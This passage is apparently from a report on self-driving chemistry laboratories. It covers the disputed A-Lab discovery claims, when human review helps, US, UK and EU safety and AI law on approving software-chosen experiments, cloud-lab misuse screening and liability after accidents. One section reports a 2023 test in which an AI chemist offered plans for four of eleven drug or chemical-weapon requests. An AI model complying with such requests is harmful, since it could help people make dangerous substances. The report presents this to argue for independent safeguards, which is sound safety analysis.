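| Calculated pattern fitted the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Someone had already reported the compound | 3 |

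One product, Mg₃NiO₄, should have given an extra peak at about 21° if magnesium and nickel had separate positions. The peak was missing, and the pattern matched a well-known mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides. People had reground and reheated the powder, which improved the synthesis but did not correct the interpretation.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they acknowledge that others might improve on their fits. In the later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis. The correction also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and it explains that the original claim of novelty meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

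The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as making a target. A powder with the right elements in shared positions could count as a success for a synthesis robot, but it is not a new ordered material. The correction is a reasonable defence of A-Lab as a machine for making powders, but it also concedes much of the criticism about discovery, since most readers would take "novel materials" to mean materials nobody had made before.

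Similar mistakes have continued. Microsoft used its MatterGen model to predict a supposedly new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which researchers then made in a disordered form. Juelsholt found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known and was in the model's training data.

### Which review would have caught it?

Having a person approve each recipe would not have helped much, because A-Lab's recipes were generally sensible. Leeman and colleagues even praise its ability to find reasonable ways of making a compound. Stopping for equipment faults would not have helped either. Over 2,455 samples, about 3.9% of operations raised an exception, all of them mechanical or communication failures. The lab could still misidentify a powder when its robots had moved every crucible correctly.

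It would have been better to catch the novelty problem before the campaign, when people approved the targets. A-Lab selected compounds that were missing from a database of known crystals, but the database of predictions contained no disordered structures to compare them with. A solid-state chemist could have asked whether each target was an ordered version of a known compound. The disordered versions of the five relatives of Naples yellow were already in the database of known crystals.

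A crystallographer could have caught the poor fits when signing off the results, because some calculated patterns missed large peaks. Other cases needed another measurement. For example, tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so even an expert may be unable to tell from the pattern whether the two elements are ordered. The right decision would have been to mark the result inconclusive until another technique could settle it.

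If an expert spent two hours on each of the 43 products, the review would take 86 hours, or about two working weeks. The robots could work on other targets in the meantime. But A-Lab stopped working on a target once its software estimated that more than half of the powder was the intended compound, so a false success could end a search too early. The software should treat each success as provisional and keep the target open until someone has checked the result.

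Human review had already failed once, because both the scientists who wrote the original paper and the journal's reviewers missed the error. Catching it depended on looking for a known material that would explain the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing every plausible known product, including unreacted ingredients, before claiming a new one. Software could do much of this search, but an expert should make the final decision until someone shows that the software is reliable on unfamiliar materials.

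A-Lab's choice of experiments looks stronger than its interpretation of the results. Its first attempts to make CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced glassy samples, and lower temperatures gave two stable by-products. The software identified which ingredients led to those by-products, tried another combination and obtained a powder that it estimated to be 75% target compound. This is the only one of the 36 successes for which Leeman and colleagues marked none of the four problems they describe.

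### Decisions that gain from people

The choice of objective is the easiest decision to justify leaving to people. An optimiser has no standard for judging its goal, so if the goal is poor, a better optimiser will only pursue it more efficiently. In Pilon and colleagues' enzyme campaign, the researchers had to decide that the side product was worth making. A language-model agent could suggest such a change, but someone still has to judge whether the new goal is worth the laboratory's time.

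People can also improve the search space, especially when equipment or measurements change. Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter argue for this in *Role of the human-in-the-loop in emerging self-driving laboratories for heterogeneous catalysis* (2025), a paper on solid catalysts. They oppose full automation as a goal and expect the main advances to come from redesigned equipment and proxy experiments, which are quick tests that stand in for slow ones. For industrial problems, they want people to keep making decisions throughout the work, and they want algorithms that can cope when the search space or data quality changes.

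Human judgement could matter when an optimiser relies on a proxy, such as a one-hour test that stands in for a year of use in a chemical plant. The optimiser will find catalysts that do well in the test, but someone has to check occasionally that they also last. Scheurer and Reuter's case is persuasive for catalysts like these, although it is an argument about how the work is done, not a comparison of laboratories with and without people.

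Human judgement helps interpretation most when a claim is new or a measurement has several possible explanations. Routine measurements need less attention. When Óptima looked for one expected fluorine signal, a fixed program could do most of the analysis, and a person only needed to check odd results such as the first zero yield.

The effect of human judgement on the choice of each next experiment has the least evidence. The Glasgow teams did better than the algorithm, but nobody knows whether this was because of the chemists' knowledge or the longer list. Researchers could find out by repeating the study, with chemists choosing ten of the 20 experiments in one group of runs and software picking ten at random in the other. If the results varied as much as the original teams' did, five runs in each group would probably be enough to detect a difference of 3.8 percentage points. At ten experiments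 a day, this would take one robot 100 days.

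## Who must approve: safety law, controlled chemicals and remote users

Employers have legal duties to the people who work around laboratory equipment, even where software chooses experiments better than chemists do. The main US and UK rules on hazardous chemicals in laboratories are older than the modern self-driving laboratory, but they apply to the work itself, whether software or a chemist planned it. Neither country's rules require a person to approve every experiment.

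### The US Laboratory Standard

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued its Laboratory Standard (29 CFR 1910.1450) in 1990. It requires employers whose laboratories use hazardous chemicals to write a chemical hygiene plan, which sets out the procedures and equipment that protect workers. The plan must state when an operation needs "prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee". The magazine Lab Manager gives work with a potentially explosive chemical as an example.

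The employer decides what goes on this list. One laboratory might require approval for any reaction above 150 °C, and another only for work with explosives. If the list omits changes to a planner's search space, the standard doesn't require anyone to approve them. The employer has to review the hygiene plan at least once a year, which is a good time to add such entries.

The employer also chooses the designee, and the standard sets no qualifications for the role. It does require the chemical hygiene officer, who advises on the plan, to be an employee with suitable training or experience. According to OSHA's *Laboratory Safety Guidance*, the employer must also actively check that the plan still works. The standard does not expressly prohibit an employer from naming a program as its designee. But approval would be meaningless if the planning program approved its own requests, and the employer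 would still be responsible for the result.

One provision requires the employer to assume that any reaction by-product of unknown composition is hazardous. This matters especially to laboratories that search through unfamiliar chemistry, because a planner running thousands of reactions may make many such by-products, and someone has to handle the plates and waste afterwards.

The original, non-mandatory appendix to OSHA's standard recommended that chemists running reactions overnight leave the lights on, put a sign on the door and plan for a loss of cooling water. This advice assumed that a chemist had chosen the reaction before going home. OSHA later replaced the appendix with newer recommendations from the National Research Council, which are also non-mandatory (Federal Register, 2013).

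The standard protects employees, so it doesn't cover an unpaid student. Federal OSHA also has no authority over state universities, although many states run their own approved plans that cover them. Two laboratories with the same robots and planner can therefore have different legal duties.

### The UK duty to assess first

In the UK, regulation 6 of the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 (COSHH) requires employers to assess the risk and take the necessary precautions before beginning any work that could expose employees to a hazardous substance. The assessment must cover the amount of each substance, the length of exposure, maintenance work and the combined effect of exposure to several substances. An employer with five or more employees must record the main findings.

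COSHH doesn't require a signature or name an approver, but whoever makes the assessment needs suitable information, instruction and training. An employer could therefore let software write the first draft but would still be responsible if the assessment was inadequate.

A single assessment can cover a whole campaign. For the palladium coupling, it might cover the solvent, catalyst and base at 110–150 °C for up to 40 runs, as long as the assessor considered the worst combination within those limits. It should also cover the technician who unblocks a tube, empties the waste bottle or opens the reactor after an overnight run, because leaving the laboratory empty reduces exposure only during the run itself.

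COSHH covers health, while the separate Dangerous Substances and Explosive Atmospheres Regulations 2002 cover fires, explosions and similar events. These regulations also require an assessment before new work starts, and the assessor must consider how the substances might interact. Checking for incompatible ingredients can therefore be a legal duty as well as good practice.

### A change of plan at two in the morning

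Suppose a chemist approves the coupling campaign at 5 p.m. and the planner submits a request at 2 a.m. The table gives only a plausible reading of each law because courts don't appear to have ruled on a similar case.

| Planner's request or result | US Laboratory Standard | UK COSHH |
|---|---|---|
| Another condition within the approved ranges | No new approval, unless the hygiene plan lists the operation | The assessment covers it if the assessor considered the full ranges |
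| Acetonitrile instead of dimethylformamide | Approval first, if the hygiene plan lists solvent changes | Review first, if the change is significant |
| 170 °C instead of 150 °C | Approval first, if the hygiene plan lists higher temperatures | Probably a significant change, so review first |
| A by-product of unknown composition | The employer must assume that it is hazardous | Review if it casts doubt on the assessment |

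Under COSHH, the employer must review the assessment "forthwith" if the work has changed significantly or there is reason to suspect that the assessment is no longer valid. Changes made overnight are not exempt. The simplest way to comply is for the software to hold any request outside the assessed limits until a competent person has looked at it.

A US laboratory can more easily get this wrong. If its hygiene plan doesn't cover solvents, the planner might switch to acetonitrile without breaking the prior-approval rule. The employer must still control exposure and, under a separate US legal duty, keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. But neither duty guarantees that anyone checks the new solvent before the pump starts.

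Neither law requires the approver to be in the building during the run. A laboratory can comply by getting approval in the afternoon, as long as the night's work stays within what was approved.

### European rules on AI and machinery

Article 2(6) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, excludes AI built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. An optimiser written only to improve reactions fits that description well, so the Act probably doesn't require human approval of its decisions.

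A language-model agent is harder to classify. According to the explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, AI systems that weren't developed solely for research remain under the Act even when researchers use them. Companies didn't develop general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 solely for research, so the exclusion shouldn't cover them, though it might cover an agent that a chemistry group built on top of one. It probably doesn't cover a planner that a company uses for both research and production.

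The Act could cover a planner without requiring a person to approve its experiments. The Act's detailed requirements for human oversight apply to high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing chemistry experiments. AI can also count as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system intended only to optimise performance doesn't have a safety function, but a camera system that stops a robotic arm when someone comes near does. The new definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, so a planner built into a heated reactor could be a borderline case.

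The Omnibus also moved most of the AI requirements for machines out of the AI Act. The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to it, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, which may leave a gap of about 18 months. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the general safety requirements still apply during that time, and the effect of the new ones will depend on what the Commission writes.

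Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the control systems of machines that learn must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour among the products that need an outside assessment before sale. These duties for manufacturers might stop a robotic arm from leaving its enclosure, but they don't require anyone to approve the next reaction.

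The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A rig built for one study probably qualifies for this exclusion. A commercial liquid handler doesn't, and a home-made platform in permanent use may not either.

The EU's 1998 directive on chemical agents at work, which applies through national laws, requires a risk assessment before any new activity with hazardous chemicals. In a self-driving laboratory in Europe, the directive controls experiments more directly than the AI Act does.

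### The Genesis Mission

The US government is also building AI-directed laboratories. In his executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump told the Department of Energy to combine its computers, data and experimental facilities into a platform for AI-assisted science. He gave the department 240 days, until July 2026, to review the robotic laboratories that could run AI-directed experiments and the technical and operational standards they would need.

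The order has requirements for security and data access, but no rule on which AI-directed experiments need a person's approval or who should give it. The operational standards would be a natural place for one. For now, contractors at the department's laboratories must follow its worker-safety rule, 10 CFR 851, which incorporates most of OSHA's general standards, including the one for laboratories. The chemical hygiene plan therefore still determines much of what needs approval at laboratories such as Argonne and Oak Ridge.

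No US or EU law appears to deal specifically with who must approve an experiment chosen by software, so employers have to work out the answer from general safety law and write it into their own procedures.

### When the requester is the danger

Safety law is mostly written for people who want their experiments to be safe. Misuse is a separate problem, because someone who wants to make something harmful will willingly sign the approval form. If that person is also the reviewer, the review will not catch the danger, even if the form requires several signatures.

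The approver has to be independent of the requester. They need to have the authority to refuse, know enough chemistry to understand the request, and they shouldn't lose anything by refusing. The last condition would be hard to meet for a junior student whose supervisor made the request, or for a salesperson at a company that charges for each experiment.

The approver's independence from the software also matters. A second copy of the model that proposed a harmful experiment may approve it on the same justification. If someone has stolen a chemist's password, the thief will receive any confirmation message sent to that account.

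A workplace risk assessment can't replace this check, because an assessor who looks only at technicians' exposure might not object to a harmful product that can be made safely in a sealed system.

### Cloud laboratories

The problem is most obvious in a cloud laboratory, where customers design experiments on a computer and the laboratory's machines and staff carry them out. Customers may never meet the people who handle their samples. Emerald Cloud Lab, a California company, has offered this service since 2014 and had more than 150 types of instrument by 2020.

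A cloud laboratory's customer can specify every step, so the laboratory isn't necessarily self-driving. But the customer can also connect planning software that reads the results and orders the next experiment. The laboratory's staff then receive requests from software they didn't choose, working for a person they may know only through an account.

The operator employs the people on site, so it has to meet the safety duties itself. A customer's approval can't replace the operator's hygiene plan or risk assessment. The operator also controls the equipment, so it is well placed to act as the independent check on misuse.

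Screening should cover both the user and the compound, because a user check alone would miss a thief with a respected chemist's account, and a compound check alone would miss a harmful substance that isn't on any list. User screening confirms who the customer is, where they work, why they need the experiment and who will receive the product. Compound screening compares the intended product and likely by-products with lists of controlled chemicals, and refers anything doubtful to an expert.

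Cloud laboratories say they review all scheduled experiments and can reject those that appear illegal or dangerous. They also argue that their detailed records make their work easier to monitor than an ordinary laboratory's. Both claims are plausible, but a record helps prevent harm only if someone checks it before the product leaves the building. It would be useful if operators published how many requests they refuse and how well their screening handles test orders from outsiders.

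In a closed loop, when to repeat the check depends on what the planner can change. If it only changes the temperature and reaction time, screening the user and target once per campaign should usually be enough. If it can choose new targets, the operator needs to screen each one, because the original approval covered a different product. Open-ended research may have no target to screen at the start, so the software should hold the first experiment with any new type of product until the check is complete.

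Operators can also require a separate approval to ship samples. Many customers need only the data, so the laboratory could destroy leftover samples by default. A customer could still learn from the data, but wouldn't receive the material without approval.

US policy is stricter on DNA synthesis than on remote chemistry. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen both sequences and customers. It also encouraged investment in automated cloud laboratories for chemistry and other fields, but did not call for an equivalent check on their users. Chemistry would be harder to screen because there is no single kind of order form to inspect, but customers would be verified in much the same way.

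### Controlled chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Laboratories need government permission to work with some compounds, and a chemist's approval of a robot's plan can't replace it. In the UK, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it an offence to produce or use the most tightly controlled chemicals without a licence. US researchers who work with controlled drugs generally have to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration.

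These laws implement international agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, prohibits the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It binds governments, which must make the prohibited activities illegal for people under their jurisdiction. Its lists of chemicals determine which sites have to make declarations or accept inspections, but the ban covers any toxic chemical, listed or not, that someone intends to use for a prohibited purpose.

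Software can check a compound against a list much more easily than it can determine what a customer intends to do with it. A screening system that checks only the lists would miss intent, and so would cover less than the Convention does. This is another reason to have a person review unusual requests, including those for legal compounds.

The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't set up an approval process for AI-planned experiments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Convention, held a global conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024, and its Scientific Advisory Board set up a temporary working group on AI in 2025. The group can advise governments, but cloud laboratories have no new duties unless a government creates them.

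### Coscientist's misuse tests and later safeguards

In an April 2023 preprint, Boiko and colleagues described an early test of whether an AI chemist, later named Coscientist, would refuse dangerous requests. The test used 11 requests involving illegal drugs or chemical weapons. The system offered plans for four and began looking up how to carry them out. It refused the other seven, five of them only after searching the web. The test covered only planning and did not include laboratory production.

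With so few requests, the true share the system would have accepted could have been anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The result also comes from a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence of how often current models refuse. It still illustrates why a laboratory shouldn't rely only on the planner to refuse bad requests, since four got through the first check and nobody knew the acceptance rate in advance.

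Developers soon added checks that didn't rely on the model's judgement. ChemCrow, for example, had a tool that compared requested compounds with a list of controlled chemicals and stopped the work if it found a match. Passing this check, like passing other automatic hazard checks, shouldn't count as approval.

For the 2026 Chan–Lam project, OpenAI says it chose a legitimate problem in medicinal chemistry that involved no toxins or weapons, and used a model that had been evaluated with the UK AI Security Institute. The system was designed to refuse harmful requests. Chemists also reviewed the plans and kept control of the equipment.

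Those chemists were a check on the model, but they were also partners in the project. If the people directing a project were the danger, the laboratory would need a reviewer from outside the project. OpenAI acknowledges that the project didn't test harmful applications, so its success in useful chemistry doesn't show how well the safeguards would resist a determined user.

### Responsibility after an accident

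Safety law places most of the responsibility on employers. OSHA fines the employer, not the worker who signed the plan. In the UK, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also gives the employer the main duty, but employees must take reasonable care of themselves and others. Senior managers can be personally liable for an offence that results from their neglect.

A laboratory head can face prosecution too. In December 2008, a fire at the University of California, Los Angeles fatally burned Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant. Prosecutors charged the university and her supervisor, the chemist Patrick Harran, with breaking state safety laws. The university settled in 2012. Harran reached an agreement in 2014, accepting responsibility for laboratory conditions without admitting guilt, and a judge later dismissed the charges. Sangji was working by hand, but the case concerned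 training, protective clothing and supervision, which a laboratory head must also provide for people working around a robot.

A software supplier's responsibility depends more on what it sold and promised. If a supplier advertises a check for incompatible reagents and the check doesn't run, an injured technician has a stronger claim than if the supplier sold only an optimiser. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive will treat software as a product, and it covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person will generally have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but won't have to prove that the supplier was careless.

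That directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a laboratory couldn't use it to recover the cost of a burnt reactor. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which includes a lot of research code. A laboratory that downloads a planner released this way may find that nobody else is liable for the planner's errors.

### The 384-experiment plan

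In a later Molecule.one project, separate from the Chan–Lam work, chemists reviewed a plan for 384 experiments, nearly all of which contained two incompatible ingredients. The mistake wasted experiments but doesn't seem to have hurt anyone. Suppose instead that the ingredients had released a toxic gas and injured a technician, and that one chemist's name was on the approval.

Reviewing all 384 experiments at ten minutes each would take 64 hours. The robots started two days after the software finished its plan, so a chemist who began at once and worked without stopping could have reviewed only 288. An employer that treated the signature as proof of a separate check on every experiment would have been asking for more than one chemist could do in that time.

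The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A named approver can easily become one, because the signature is simple to find after an accident, while the decision to allow only two days for the review may not be written down.

But the size of the plan doesn't fully excuse the approver, because a chemist could have looked for a conflict by reading the list of ingredients once. If the only fault had been a tenfold overdose in experiment 217, however, a chemist who had carefully checked the shared ingredients and settings could reasonably have missed it.

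| Party | What they could reasonably have done | When they would deserve most of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Named approver | Check the shared ingredients, ranges and settings | They knew of the conflict, or signed without reading |
| Laboratory head | Set the size of the plan, choose a qualified reviewer and allow enough time | They relied on a review that nobody could complete |
| Operator | Assess the risk to its staff and provide ventilation and limits on quantity | It ran the plan without its own safety assessment |
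| Software supplier | Test its hazard checks and disclose what they miss | It promised a check that didn't work |

More than one party can be at fault. In this example, the operator and the laboratory head probably deserve most of the blame, since they decided how to review the plan and how to protect the technician if the review failed. That would change if the approver had ignored an obvious warning or the supplier had hidden a known defect. If the reaction was unknown to chemists and the laboratory had taken sensible precautions, nobody may have been at fault.

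An injured technician may not be able to sue the party most responsible. US workers' compensation generally pays for an injury without proof of fault, but in return it usually prevents the worker from suing the employer. A lawyer might therefore sue the software supplier even if the employer's review was the bigger failure, and the result might not show who could best have prevented the accident.

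A better approval form would state what the chemist checked. For the 384 experiments, it could record that the chemist reviewed the ingredients, ranges and shared settings but not the individual vials, and that software limits covered the amounts in each vial. The laboratory head would sign separately to accept those limits as sufficient. After an accident, investigators could compare each signature with a task the signer was able to do.
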